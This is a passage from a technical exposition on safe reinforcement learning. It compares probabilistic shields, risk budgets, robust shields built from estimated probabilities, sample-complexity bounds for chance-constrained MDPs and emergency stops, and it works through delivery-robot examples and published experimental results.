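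A list of permitted actions that depends only on the current state can't solve this problem. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) had already made this point with a small example. Moldovan and Abbeel call a policy safe if an agent recalled at a random time could return to its starting state with at least a given probability. In their example, two policies both begin with action a in the start state S and pass through state B. One then keeps alternating between actions a and b, and is safe when the required probability is 0.8. The other repeats a third action, c, and is certain to end up in a state it can never leave. Action a in S can't be classed as safe or unsafe, because a safe policy and an unsafe policy both use it. Whether a policy is safe also depends on what the agent does next and how often. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore apply the safety requirement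 to whole policies, which they compute by linear programming over expected visits.

A shield with a memory would be enough for the ten aisles, because it could count the crossings and stop the robot once the total risk reached the limit. But when the risk limit is above zero, even a shield that remembers the whole run can't always be both safe and maximally permissive, as the 2018 shield is at a limit of zero.

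### A shield sees only one branch

Heck and colleagues prove that this is impossible. Their example has five states: a start, a left branch, a right branch, a safe end and a violation state. From the start, the agent goes to each branch with probability 0.5. In either branch, it can take a harmless action that leads to the safe end or a dangerous action that leads to the violation state with certainty. The risk limit is 0.5.

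| Action in left branch | Action in right branch | Risk | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| harmless | harmless | 0 | yes |
| dangerous | harmless | 0.5 | yes |
| harmless | dangerous | 0.5 | yes |
| dangerous | dangerous | 1 | no |

Either dangerous action is acceptable if the agent wouldn't take the other one. In any one run, though, the agent visits only one branch.

Suppose a shield is both safe and maximally permissive, and the agent proposes the dangerous action wherever it ends up. When the run reaches the left branch, the shield can either change this action or allow it.

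If the shield changes the proposal, it would also change the proposal of an agent that is dangerous only on the left, because the run so far and the proposal are identical in both cases. That agent's policy is safe, so the shield isn't maximally permissive.

If the shield leaves the choice alone, it has to change the dangerous action in the right branch, or the risk would be 1. But then it also changes the choice of an agent that acts dangerously only on the right, even though that agent's policy is safe too. So the shield isn't maximally permissive in this case either, which completes the proof.

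The same argument works for any limit strictly between 0 and 1. For a limit of 0.1, let the start lead to each branch with probability 0.1 and otherwise straight to the safe end. One dangerous action then gives a risk of 0.1, and two give 0.2. For a limit of 0.9, let the start lead straight to the violation state with probability 0.8 and to each branch with probability 0.1. There is no conflict at a limit of 0, because neither dangerous action is acceptable.

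Giving the shield more memory doesn't help, because the record of a run that went left doesn't show what the agent would have done on the right. Randomising doesn't help either. Heck and colleagues allow the shield to replace a choice with any mixture of actions, but a fully permissive shield can't replace any of a safe policy's choices.

The theorem depends on the shield observing only the history of the run and the agent's current choice. A supervisor that could read the agent's whole policy in advance could compute its risk and replace the policy only if it was unsafe. This is hard to do with a large neural network, and the policy keeps changing while the agent is learning. Another solution is to make the agent declare in advance how it will divide the permitted risk among the branches.

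### Assuming the best or the worst

Since a shield can't see the other branches, it has to assume something about them. Heck and colleagues' optimistic shield assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible everywhere outside the current run. It keeps a tally of the extra risk from the agent's choices so far:

extra risk = Σ Pr(hₖ) · (Q(sₖ, dₖ) − R(sₖ)).

The sum covers the states sₖ that the run has passed through, including the current one. Q(sₖ, dₖ) is the lowest risk still achievable after the agent's choice dₖ, which may be a mixture of actions, and Pr(hₖ) is the probability of reaching that point under the choices made. The shield accepts a choice if the sum stays at or below p minus the minimal risk from the start. Otherwise it restricts the agent to the actions of lowest risk.

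For the ten aisles, the tally is 0.1 after one crossing, 0.19 after two and 0.271 after three. At a limit of 0.2, the shield therefore allows two crossings and stops the robot before the third.

The pessimistic shield instead assumes that the agent takes the greatest possible risk wherever it can, and accepts a risky choice only if the total risk would still be within the limit. Jansen and colleagues had briefly considered a rule that also assumes the worst about later choices, with a fixed limit for each action. They noted that it could leave the agent with no permitted action and might be too restrictive. Heck and colleagues avoid the first problem by always allowing the safest actions.

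Suppose the original delivery robot has a risk limit of 0.1 and chooses the short route or the detour with probability 0.5 each. The short route contributes a risk of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The optimistic shield accepts this choice, which uses up the whole allowance, and then forces the robot to stop if it ends up in the aisle. The pessimistic shield assumes that the robot will cross, which would bring the risk to 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.03 = 0.115, so it rejects the choice at Start and makes the robot take the detour. If the robot's policy was always to stop in the aisle, the policy was safe and the pessimistic shield interfered unnecessarily. A robot that chooses the detour with probability 1 may cross under either shield, because its total risk can't exceed 0.03.

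For this robot, the optimistic shield is both safe and maximally permissive. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the robot makes no later decisions outside the aisle, so the tally includes all the relevant risk. In the example with two branches, the optimistic shield is unsafe. A dangerous action on the left adds 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to the tally, which is just within the limit. A dangerous action on the right adds the same amount in a different run, so the shield allows both, and the total risk is 1. With a hundred equally likely branches, the risk can reach 1 even when the limit is 0.01.

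Heck and colleagues prove that the optimistic shield never changes a safe policy, but it guarantees only that the choices in each run match those of some safe policy, which may differ between runs. The pessimistic shield makes every policy safe, but it may reject a choice whenever the choices so far could also belong to an unsafe policy. In the example with two branches, it blocks both dangerous actions and so does no better than a zero-risk shield.

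### Sharing out the risk

A safe shield can do better by fixing in advance how much risk to allow on each branch. In the example, it can allow the dangerous action on the left and forbid it on the right, or the other way round. It can also allow the action with probability up to q on the left and up to 1 − q on the right. The highest possible risk is then 0.5q + 0.5(1 − q) = 0.5 for any q.

Heck and colleagues call a shield like this saturated, meaning that it is safe but would become unsafe if it allowed any further policy. A saturated shield exists for every MDP and every limit that some policy can meet, but there are usually many. Those in the example allow different policies, and none is more permissive than the others. If the dangerous action earns more on the left, the designer should allow it there, but the definition of saturated doesn't depend on rewards.

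Their method starts with a shield that permits only the safest actions, then uses a log of the agent's earlier runs to decide which other choices to permit. Each entry consists of a history and the choice that the agent proposed after it. The method adds this choice to the shield if every policy that the enlarged shield would allow has a risk of at most p, and otherwise skips the entry. The resulting shield, called the offline shield, converges to a saturated shield given enough entries, though possibly not in finite time.

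The order of the log affects which actions the shield allows. If the first entry is a dangerous action on the left, the shield allows it and will never allow one on the right, even if the one on the right would be much more useful. Heck and colleagues suggest filtering the early entries so that useless choices don't use up the allowed risk.

The online version needs no log. In the first episode, the agent uses a shield that permits only the safest actions, and the shield records what the agent proposes. After the episode, the method tries to add the recorded choices to the shield in the same way, and the agent uses the updated shield in the next episode. The shield therefore blocks a new risky choice the first time the agent proposes it, even if the risk limit leaves ample room for it.

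The shield is updated only between episodes because updating it during one would be unsafe. Whether a run went left or right, the shield would add the dangerous action on that side and allow it at once. Each update looks safe by itself, but an agent that always chooses the dangerous action would have a risk of 1. Waiting until the episode ends prevents this because the shield's permissions are fixed before chance picks the branch.

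The limit applies to each episode rather than to training as a whole, so at p = 0.2, a thousand training episodes could include about 200 violations.

### How the shields compare

Heck and colleagues tested the shields on the slippery grid, two drone-delivery problems and a power-management problem, each at three risk limits. For every problem they used a greedy agent that ignores safety, a timid one trained to prefer safe choices, and a random one. They built the offline shields from a million steps of the agent's behaviour.

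The table shows the greedy agent in the smaller drone problem, which has 1,859 states, at a limit of 0.2. The memoryless shield is a version of the offline shield that depends only on the current state. Speeds include the time to simulate the drone, and memory is the peak use beyond that of the simulation alone.

| Shield | Risk | Choices allowed | Checks per second | Extra memory (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
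| none | 0.240 | all | – | – |
| zero-risk | 0 | 20.7% | 2,700 | 2 |
| relative | 0 | 20.7% | 2,600 | 2 |
| additive | 0.240 | about 100% | 2,600 | 2 |
| optimistic | 0.242 | about 100% | 1,800 | 4 |
| pessimistic | 0 | 20.7% | 2,300 | 2 |
| memoryless | 0.054 | 23.9% | 1,200 | 194 |
| online | 0.160 | 53.8% | 700 | 432 |
| offline | 0.200 | 65.6% | 1,600 | 229 |

The optimistic figure is slightly above the unshielded one because it comes from simulations. The additive and optimistic shields had almost no effect here, and the relative and pessimistic ones were as strict as the zero-risk shield. Only the offline and online shields kept the risk within the limit while allowing more than half of the agent's choices.

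The additive rule is often either too strict or too lenient. In the same drone problem, with a limit of 0.05, it allowed 21.1 per cent of choices, hardly more than the zero-risk shield. In the power-management problem, it left the greedy agent's risk at 0.479 under all three limits, even 0.01.

The additive rule did better than the offline shield, however, in the larger drone problem, which has about 87,000 states. Without a shield, the greedy agent had a risk of 0.912. At a limit of 0.2, the additive rule reduced this to 0.139 and allowed 91.5 per cent of choices. The offline shield reached the limit and allowed only 74.3 per cent, probably because it had used some of its allowed risk on early entries in the log that turned out not to matter much. But the additive rule itself gave no guarantee of staying within the limit, and Heck and colleagues consider its threshold hard to tune.

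The offline shield also did badly with the random agent in the smaller drone problem. At a limit of 0.2, it allowed 72.2 per cent of choices, the same as the zero-risk shield, and the risk was zero to three decimal places. A random agent seldom repeats a long sequence of moves, so permissions tied to exact histories are of little use. The memoryless shield, which can apply what it has learned about a state regardless of how the agent reached it, allowed 81.2 per cent. In the power-management problem at the same limit, the memoryless shield allowed practically all the random agent's choices, compared with 84.1 per cent for the offline shield. The random agent's risk there was only 0.131, below the limit, so a perfect shield would not have interfered.

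The memoryless shield does worse when history matters. For the greedy agent in the larger drone problem, it allowed 16 per cent of choices at every limit, no more than the zero-risk shield.

None of the shields is very slow, and none needed more than 500 megabytes of extra memory. Long episodes slow the online shield the most. In the smaller drone problem, it made about 2,200 checks a second with 10-step episodes and 300 with 200-step episodes. For most combinations of problem and agent, the offline shield was close to its final permissiveness after 40,000 steps.

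The main practical obstacle is that the safety guarantee requires the complete MDP with exact probabilities. Jansen and colleagues could use a reduced model of Pac-Man because they didn't guarantee a limit on the risk of a whole run. Heck and colleagues leave reduced models for future work.

### A limit on each action in MiniGrid

Designers may still prefer a threshold rule because it is simple. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a tool that adds shields to ordinary reinforcement-learning programs written in Python. The paper also presents MiniGridSafe, which adds slippery tiles and moving opponents to MiniGrid, a popular collection of small grid worlds, and automatically generates the model that the shield needs.

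Their shield allows an action if R(s, a) is at most a fixed threshold. If no action meets the threshold, it allows those with the lowest risk. If the agent can always stop without harm, the minimal risk is zero and this rule is the same as the additive rule. Otherwise it is stricter, because the minimal risk counts towards the threshold.

They tested the shield in two environments, with five training runs for each setting. In one, the agent had to reach a goal near lava, on tiles where it could slip north or south with probability 0.1. With thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, the shield kept the agent at a distance from the lava. The agent earned high rewards early in training and had only a few violations. Some violations are expected because the threshold limits the risk of each decision, not of the whole run. Without a shield, the agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but slipped into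 the lava throughout training.

In the other environment, an opponent patrolled the grid and the agent had to avoid it on the way to the goal. The threshold was zero, and the shield assumed the opponent would always make the worst possible move. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and consistently avoided the opponent. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid it effectively, and its reward stayed low.

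## Carrying a risk budget from state to state, with known and estimated probabilities

At a positive risk limit, a shield can't assess a dangerous choice without information about what the agent would do in the branches that the run didn't take. The 2025 shield by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues gets this information from the agent. The agent carries a risk budget, the highest probability of a violation still permitted from the current state onwards. Before each move, it must declare its budget for every state it could reach next.

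### How the budget changes

The budget at the start state is p. At each step, the agent chooses an action, or a mixture of actions, and assigns a budget to each possible next state. Its choice has to meet two conditions:

- The average of the new budgets, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, must not exceed the current budget.
- No state may get a budget below β(s), an upper bound on its minimal risk, which we can compute by interval iteration.

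After each transition, the agent continues with the budget it declared for the state it reached. A violation state has β = 1, so a move with a 10 per cent chance of a collision uses at least 0.1 from the budget.

Suppose the delivery robot has a risk limit of 0.015 and takes the detour. It needs no budget in Delivered, so the first condition is

0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × b(Aisle) ≤ 0.015,

and Aisle can have a budget of 0.05. If the robot ends up there and crosses with probability c, its risk is 0.1c, which must not exceed 0.05. It can therefore cross half the time, and otherwise it has to stop. The expected reward is 7 + 0.3 × 0.5 × 9 = 8.35, the same as the linear program gave.

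Other declarations are just as safe but give less reward. If the robot assigns 0.005 to Delivered, where that risk can't be used, only 0.038 is left for Aisle and the reward falls to 8.035. The robot could also use the whole budget on the short route, taking it 7.5 per cent of the time and never crossing the aisle, for a reward of 7.375. The shield permits all of these declarations, and the agent has to learn which one gives the highest reward.

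The budget also makes replanning consistent. If the robot replans in the aisle, it uses the limit of 0.05 recorded there instead of the original 0.015, so it still crosses half the time. The budget carries over from step to step, unlike the additive shield's allowance, which starts afresh at each one. The earlier robot has ten aisles to cross, each with a collision risk of 0.1, and a limit of 0.2. After one successful crossing, its budget is (0.2 − 0.1)/0.9, or about 0.111. After two, it is about 0.012, so the robot may attempt the third crossing only about 12 per cent of the time.

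### Why the total risk stays within p

We prove by induction on n that the probability of a violation within n moves never exceeds the current budget. This holds for n = 0 because the probability is 1 in a violation state, where the budget is also 1, and 0 elsewhere. Now suppose it holds for n moves. The probability of a violation within n + 1 moves is the average, over the next states, of the probability of a violation within n moves from there. Each of those probabilities is at most the budget declared for that next state, and by the first condition, the average of those budgets is at most the current budget. The bound therefore holds for every n, so the risk from the start state is at most p.

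This argument does not depend on how good the policy is, so it also covers the random policy with which training begins. The limit therefore applies to every training episode, not just to the finished policy.

The second condition ensures that the agent never runs out of permitted choices. From a state with a budget of at least β(s), it can always take the action with the lowest expected β and give each next state s′ a budget of β(s′). This works if β doesn't rise when we apply one more round of value iteration to it. If β were an underestimate, the agent could get stuck. At the busy crossing, for example, 100 rounds of value iteration gave only 0.317, so an agent could arrive with a budget of 0.32 and have no way to stay within it.

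If β equals the minimal risk, the shield also permits every safe policy. For any such policy, we can set the budget at each state it may reach to the policy's risk from that state. These budgets average out correctly, and none is below the minimal risk. The shield therefore permits the best safe policy. In practice β is slightly too high, which rules out some policies, but the best permitted reward approaches the true optimum as β approaches the minimal risk.

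This last result requires that some policy have a risk strictly below p. Suppose the delivery robot has no stop actions and the limit is 0.03, which is exactly the robot's minimal risk. If β(Start) came out as 0.0301, we couldn't build the shield, although a safe policy exists.

Because the budget records the relevant part of the history, the agent needs no other memory, which resolves the difficulty with agents that can wait forever. In the earlier example with a limit of 0.16, each try had a 0.02 chance of a violation and a 0.9 chance of leading back to the start. If a try leads back to the start, a budget of b becomes (b − 0.02)/0.9, so the budget falls from 0.16 to 0.156, then to 0.151 and so on. After fifteen such tries, 0.0057 is left. That permits a sixteenth try with probability 0.29, after which the agent waits forever. It reaches the goal with probability 0.64, the same as the agent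 that tossed a coin at the start.

### Why this doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem

Heck and colleagues proved that a shield that observes only the history of the run and the agent's current choice of action cannot be both safe and maximally permissive at a limit strictly between 0 and 1. The budget shield seems to be both, but the theorem does not cover it because it also receives the declared budgets.

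In the theorem's example, the two branches are equally likely and the limit is 0.5. The agent must now declare a budget for each branch before chance picks one, and the two budgets must average at most 0.5. It can declare 1 on the left, which permits the dangerous action there, and 0 on the right, or the reverse, or 0.5 on both. It can't declare 1 on both, which it would need to do to take the dangerous action on both sides.

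A designer who builds a saturated shield also divides the risk among the branches in advance, but without considering reward. With budgets, the agent divides the risk itself and can learn to put it where it brings the most reward.

The disadvantage is that we can't place this shield behind a finished policy that outputs only actions unless somebody supplies the declarations. If a fixed rule supplied them, such as an equal budget for both branches, the rule and the shield together would be a shield of the kind the theorem covers. It would interfere with an agent that is dangerous only on the left, although that agent is safe.

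### Experiments with known probabilities

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues combined the shield with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm that improves a neural-network policy in small steps. They tested the combination in six simulated environments.

| Environment | Task | States | Risk limit | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | keep a data buffer from emptying, with at most 20 fast refills in 40 steps | 462 | 0.001 | 25,000 |
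| Colour bomb, 9 × 9 | reach a coloured zone without touching a bomb | 81 | 0.05 | 25,000 |
| Colour bomb, 15 × 15 | the same, but the rewarded zone changes at random | 900 | 0.05 | 100,000 |
| Bridge crossing, two versions | reach the far side without falling into lava | 400 | 0.01 | 200,000 |
| Pac-Man, 15 × 19 | collect coins and avoid one ghost | over 100,000 | 0.01 | 500,000 |

The Pac-Man figure is for an abstraction that leaves out the coins, since they don't affect safety. The agent still sees the coins and learns to collect them. The agent moves in a wrong direction with probability 0.1 in the colour bomb grids and 0.04 in the bridge grids.

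The shielded learner kept to the risk limit throughout training in every environment. In the colour bomb and bridge tasks, it reached an expected reward at or near the maximum of 1. In media streaming, where safety and reward conflict, its reward improved but stayed below zero.

The comparison included two algorithms for constrained problems, PPO-Lagrangian and CPO. PPO-Lagrangian subtracts a penalty for violations and adjusts its size during training, while CPO restricts each policy update to respect a cost limit. Both seemed to learn the constraint, but the shielded learner earned significantly more than either. The strict limits may have contributed to this gap, so Hamel-De le Court and colleagues repeated some of the tests with a limit of 0.5, averaging over three runs instead of the usual ten. CPO then found the best policy in media streaming and the smaller colour bomb grid, though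 much more slowly than the shielded learner. PPO-Lagrangian failed in both. Neither algorithm converged within a million steps on the bridges or the larger colour bomb grid.

The shielded learner was slightly slower than ordinary PPO, which ignores safety, in most environments and much slower on the bridges. There, an agent that ignores the lava can walk straight ahead, while a safe agent has to find the bridge or a long way round. The shielded learner never needed more than about 100,000 steps.

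Part of the slowdown may come from the larger set of choices. The agent has to learn both actions and budgets for the next states, and the permitted mixtures of actions change with the budget, which is awkward for a neural network with a fixed number of outputs. Each mixture needs at most two actions, for the same reason that the robot's linear program randomised in only one state. The network therefore outputs an ordered pair of actions. If the first action fits the budget, the agent takes it. If only the second fits, the agent takes the first as often as the budget allows and the second the rest of the time. In the aisle with a budget of 0.05, "cross, stop" means crossing half the time. If neither action fits, a formula picks a weighted average of the permitted mixtures, so "cross, cross" means crossing a third of the time.

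### Probabilities known only within a range

The guarantee so far requires exact transition probabilities for everything that affects safety. If we estimate them from data, we can instead use a robust MDP, in which each action has a set of possible probability distributions. The worst-case risk of a policy is its risk if an imagined adversary picks the most harmful distribution from the set at every step. To find the lowest worst-case risk, we use value iteration with an extra maximum:

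x(s) ← min over actions a of (max over distributions P in the set for s and a of Σ P(s′) · x(s′)).

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) extends the budget shield to such models. The average of the new budgets must now stay within the current budget for every distribution in the set. The agent may also declare different budgets for the same next state depending on its action.

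They build the sets from samples. For each transition, they count how often it occurred and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval, a range that contains the true probability with at least a chosen confidence. Suppose we know everything about the delivery robot except how often the detour leads to the aisle and how often crossing causes a collision. We sample each action equally often and happen to observe the true frequencies, 0.3 and 0.1. With 95 per cent intervals and a limit of 0.015, we get:

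| Samples per action | Highest probability of reaching Aisle | Highest probability of a collision | Permitted crossing | True risk | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.400 | 0.176 | 21% | 0.006 | 7.57 |
| 1,000 | 0.330 | 0.120 | 38% | 0.011 | 8.02 |
| 10,000 | 0.309 | 0.106 | 46% | 0.014 | 8.24 |
| exact model | 0.300 | 0.100 | 50% | 0.015 | 8.35 |

With few samples, the robot uses less than half the risk it is allowed. A shield that treated the observed frequencies as exact would let it use more, but could be unsafe. If the true collision probability is 0.1, the chance of five or fewer collisions in 100 crossings is about 6 per cent. After five collisions, the shield would estimate the probability as 0.05 and let the robot cross every time it reached the aisle. The robot's true risk would then be 0.03, twice the limit. The interval for five collisions in 100 crossings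 extends to 0.113, so it still includes the true probability.

### What the robust shield guarantees

The first of the paper's two main theorems for robust MDPs states that an agent that obeys the shield always has a permitted choice and stays within the risk limit whatever the adversary does. The second limits how much reward the shield can cost. Let e be the largest error in β, the upper bound on worst-case minimal risk, and let

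ε = e / (e + p − β(Start)).

If the total reward of a run never exceeds B in absolute value, then for every safe policy there is a permitted one that earns at most 2Bε less. For the delivery robot, B is 15. If β is too high by 0.001 everywhere except in Collision, then at p = 0.015 we get ε = 1/15 and a possible loss of 2. With an error of 0.0001, the possible loss is 0.2. When the risk limit is small, the theorem gives a useful bound only if β is very accurate.

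If the shield uses an abstraction, the second theorem also requires that the sequence of abstract states and actions determine the sequence of real ones. Leaving out Pac-Man's coins meets this condition, because the path he has taken determines which coins are left.

Further theorems extend both results to the real MDP, provided that its probabilities lie within the intervals. All the intervals must be right at once, so the permitted chance of error has to be divided among them. An MDP with 100 states and four actions could have 40,000 transitions. For an overall confidence of 95 per cent, each interval may then have a chance of about one in 800,000 of being wrong. With large samples, such intervals are only about two and a half times as wide as 95 per cent intervals.

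However, sampling alone can't show that a transition is impossible. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume either that we know which transitions can occur or that every possible transition has at least a known minimum probability. If this minimum is 0.01 and an action always leads to the same state, we would need 368 samples to rule out any other outcome with a 95 per cent interval.

The 95 per cent confidence refers to the data, not to the runs, so if the data are misleading, the shield may exceed the limit in every later run. With p = 0.01, the probability of a violation in the first run could be as high as 0.06 if we include the chance of misleading data. To get a very low overall risk, we have to raise the confidence as well as lower p.

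The experiments used two variants each of media streaming, colour bomb and Pac-Man, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state-action pair. For slippery Pac-Man, small samples gave intervals so wide that no shield could meet the limit. Wherever the researchers could build a robust shield, the agents met the required level of safety, and their rewards approached those of agents with an exact model as the number of samples increased. Agents with shields based on the observed frequencies earned high rewards but often fell short of the required safety level with small and moderate samples.

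Each measurement of safety used only 15 episodes, so one violation changed the result by almost 7 percentage points. A test this small can expose a badly unsafe shield, but we have to rely on the theorems to confirm that a strict limit holds.

### While the data are still coming in

The samples came from a simulator that could try every action in every state. If we had to collect them with a real delivery robot, 100 crossings would cause about ten collisions before the shield existed, and the robust shield's guarantee does not cover this stage.

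*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that collects its own data during training. The agent knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are, and every episode begins in the same start state. After every 1,000 episodes, the program re-estimates the probabilities and computes a new shield.

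The shield is a threshold rule and has no budget. It permits an action if the estimated probability of a violation in the next 100 steps is at most 0.05, assuming the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. If no action qualifies, it permits those within 0.01 of the safest. By default, it uses the worst case within intervals that narrow as data arrive. These intervals have no statistical guarantee, but they narrow faster than intervals that have one.

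A cautious shield can prevent the agent from collecting the data that would show an action to be safe. To avoid this, the agent takes a random action 5 per cent of the time, which may be one the shield would block. In a 100-step episode, the chance of at least one random action is over 99 per cent, so no limit on risk holds during training, even if the estimates are perfect.

In most of the five test environments, the agent nevertheless had about as many violations during training as one with a shield based on the true probabilities. An agent with no shield generally had more. The table shows the final policies with the default settings, averaged over 100 repetitions.

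| Environment | Danger | States | Reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | another plane that changes altitude at random | 1,665 | 14.89 | 8.3% |
| Antlion | slipping towards a predator | 400 | 5.27 | 4.5% |
| Sinkholes | holes on the way to several goals | 400 | 57.05 | 3.6% |
| Crossroads | a rewarding road with a risk of slipping | 202 | 5.12 | 0.0% |
| Gravity | falling into a gravity well | 2,000 | 8.27 | 3.9% |

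In the gravity task, the unshielded agent earned 30.35 but crashed in 99.2 per cent of episodes. A shielded agent given the true probabilities earned 19.86 and crashed in 4.5 per cent, so not knowing the probabilities reduced the reward by more than half. The aircraft result exceeds 5 per cent because the threshold applies to each decision and the shield often had to fall back on the least dangerous action.

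Looking further ahead made a large difference in two environments. The roads in the crossroads task are 100 steps long. When the shield looked 75 steps ahead or fewer, the agent took the rewarding road and 40.1 per cent of episodes were unsafe, but when the shield looked 100 steps ahead, the agent took the safe road. In the gravity task, extending the lookahead from 6 steps to 200 reduced the share of unsafe episodes from 47.1 to 1.5 per cent, but also reduced the reward from 24.61 to 1.24.

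More frequent updates didn't always help. Updating the shield every 250 episodes instead of every 1,000 raised the reward from 57.05 to 78.71 in the sinkholes task. In the antlion task, it lowered the reward to −10.74 and more than doubled the share of unsafe episodes.

Worst-case estimates can even make the final policy less safe, as happened in the aircraft task. Suppose an agent has taken one route 1,000 times with 80 collisions and another 10 times with none. With 95 per cent Clopper–Pearson intervals, the risk could be as high as 0.10 on the first route and 0.31 on the second. A shield based on these upper bounds therefore keeps the agent on the first route, although the second may be much safer. Brorholt and colleagues suggest starting with an optimistic shield, which uses best-case estimates, and tightening the threshold later.

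If we don't know which transitions are possible, the agent has to learn those too. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) starts with no model. The program arranges the agent's experience in a tree, with one branch for each recorded sequence of inputs, and merges points that were followed by similar results. It then computes a shield from the smaller model. Suppose a robot has hit a wall after going forward three times from a doorway. If another place looks similar in the data, the shield can block the same moves there before the robot hits anything.

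The standard merging algorithm treats two points as similar unless the data contain a counterexample. Early in training there are few counterexamples, so a shield built this way would block many safe actions. Waga and colleagues merge two points only if a long enough stretch of experience supports it. Their shield also permits any action the agent hasn't tried, so it doesn't prevent the first accident of each kind. In their experiments, the shield significantly reduced undesired events during training and often led to a better final controller.

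An agent needs some safety information in advance to stay within a risk limit from its first real step. This could be a baseline policy already known to be safe, as in Mazumdar and colleagues' method, or enough earlier data to build a robust shield.

### How much data a probability limit requires

Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, ask how many samples an agent needs to find a good policy under a limit on the probability of high costs. Their constraint is

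P(c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ≤ d) ≥ 1 − δ,

where cₜ is the cost at step t. Because later costs count for less, this isn't quite the same as avoiding violation states.

They also keep a budget, but it is the cost the agent can still incur in the current run without exceeding the limit, and it shrinks by each step's cost. Including the remaining budget in the state lets them calculate the probability of exceeding the limit backwards, one step at a time. As with the robust shield, one set of samples per state-action pair covers every policy, so policies don't need separate tests.

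With S states and A actions, and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the number of samples needed is

S · A · [1/((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1/((1 − γ)ρ²)].

Here ε is the loss of reward we accept, and ρ is a safety margin. The resulting policy must exceed the cost limit with probability at most δ, but we compare its reward only with policies that exceed the limit with probability at most δ − ρ. Lu and Yi prove that this many samples are enough and that, in the worst case, no method can succeed with substantially fewer.

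The first term is the number of samples needed to learn to earn reward, and is the same as for an MDP with no safety limit. The second is the number needed to certify safety close to the limit. For γ = 0.99, ε = 0.5 and ρ = 0.005, each term is 4 million samples per state-action pair. Halving the safety margin would quadruple the second term.

The upper bound applies to deterministic policies and assumes that each action has only a few possible outcomes. It also assumes access to a program that solves the resulting planning problem, which may be very hard. The agent must be able to sample any action in any state, so the bound doesn't cover safety during data collection.

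They tested the method on a simulated electricity network with 14 nodes and one battery. The limit allowed a 15 per cent probability of excessive overload on the power lines. With 1,500 samples per state-action pair, the method returned a policy in 59 of 60 trials. With 5,000, it found the best policy every time. A method that limited the expected cost instead, strictly enough to imply the same probability limit, returned no policy with up to 10,000 samples. After a million samples, its policy earned a reward of 4.455, slightly less than the best policy's 4.464.

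For policies that choose actions at random, Lu and Yi give a second algorithm, which learns directly from complete runs. It may not find the best policy, but it tests its final candidate on new runs and rejects it if the evidence of safety is too weak. With one constraint, a margin of 0.01 and 95 per cent confidence, this test takes about 74,000 runs. A candidate that fails in 1 per cent of them would fail about 740 times during the test alone, which is acceptable in a simulator but hardly on a public road.

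## Emergency stops during training

Many simulated training tasks end a run early when it goes wrong. In the classic pole-balancing problem, the run ends once the pole tilts past a fixed angle. On a real robot, a person can do the same by pressing a stop button. The person only needs to recognise trouble, not know the transition probabilities. For the learner, the run ends in an absorbing state, and what it learns from this depends on the reward for that ending.

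### Stopping outside the states an expert visits

In *Mo' States Mo' Problems*, Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa (2019) stop the learner when it leaves the "support set", the states that an expert normally visits. The run then ends with no further reward. They mainly want to speed up learning, rather than make it safer. A robot that has to cross a cluttered room, for instance, doesn't need to explore the rooms next door.

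A human supervisor can decide on the spot what counts as leaving the set. Alternatively, a program can build the set from recordings of the expert:

1. Record n runs and note which states the expert visits. The expert's actions aren't needed, so videos may be enough.
2. For each state, work out the share of runs that visit it at least once.
3. Remove the states with the lowest shares, as long as the shares of all removed states add up to no more than an allowance ξ.
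4. Train with any learning algorithm and end each run when it leaves the remaining states.

If we remove only states that the expert never visits, the best policy under the stops earns at least as much as the expert, because the expert's policy still works. If we also remove states that the expert visits occasionally, some reward may be lost. Suppose each step gives a reward between 0 and 1 and a run lasts at most H steps. If the shares are accurate, the expert enters a removed state in a run with probability at most ξ. Each such run loses at most H, so the average loss is at most ξH. With H = 100 and ξ = 0.01, that is 1 out of a possible 100. This bound compares only with the expert, and a better policy might go through states that the expert never visits.

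With estimated shares, the loss is at most (ξ + ε)H with probability at least 1 − S·exp(−2ε²n/S²), where S is the number of states. For 100 states, ε = 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence, this guarantee requires about 3.8 million expert runs. In a test on a small grid, however, ten runs were enough to build a very good support set.

In return, the learner has less to explore. One bound that Ainsworth and colleagues cite for the total reward lost while learning over T steps is of order

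√(HSAT) + H²S²A,

where A is the number of actions. Halving the number of states reduces the first term by 29 per cent and the second by 75 per cent. But any loss from removing useful states recurs in every run, while the loss from learning grows more and more slowly. Stops therefore help most when training is short. For longer training, Ainsworth and colleagues suggest starting with the stops and then continuing without them.

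They tested this on a slippery grid called FrozenLake, where the action "left" moves the character left, up or down with equal probability. They turned the holes in the ice into traps from which the character escapes with probability 0.01 at each step. Replacing the least-visited half of the states with stops hardly reduced the final reward of two learning algorithms, but made them learn far faster. Replacing more states eventually cut off the route to the goal. The method also worked well when they made the expert worse by adding noise to its estimates.

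For continuous tasks, a stop occurred when any state variable left a range set from runs of the best policy trained without stops. Over 48 training runs per task, the learners with stops improved faster and more reliably. In a pendulum task, the learner without stops began by spinning the pendulum as fast as it could. In HalfCheetah, a task with a running robot, many learners without stops flipped onto their backs and scooted along. The stops removed such states, and the resulting policies ran better.

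### A stop that comes too late

This kind of stop occurs only after the learner leaves the support set. Suppose an expert delivery robot always takes the detour and stops if it ends up in the aisle. The support set is then Start, Aisle, Delivered and Halted. The short route ends either in Delivered, which is in the set, or in Collision, which isn't. Stopping the learner in Collision changes nothing, since the crash has already happened and earned no reward. The short route is still worth 12, so the learner takes it and crashes one time in five.

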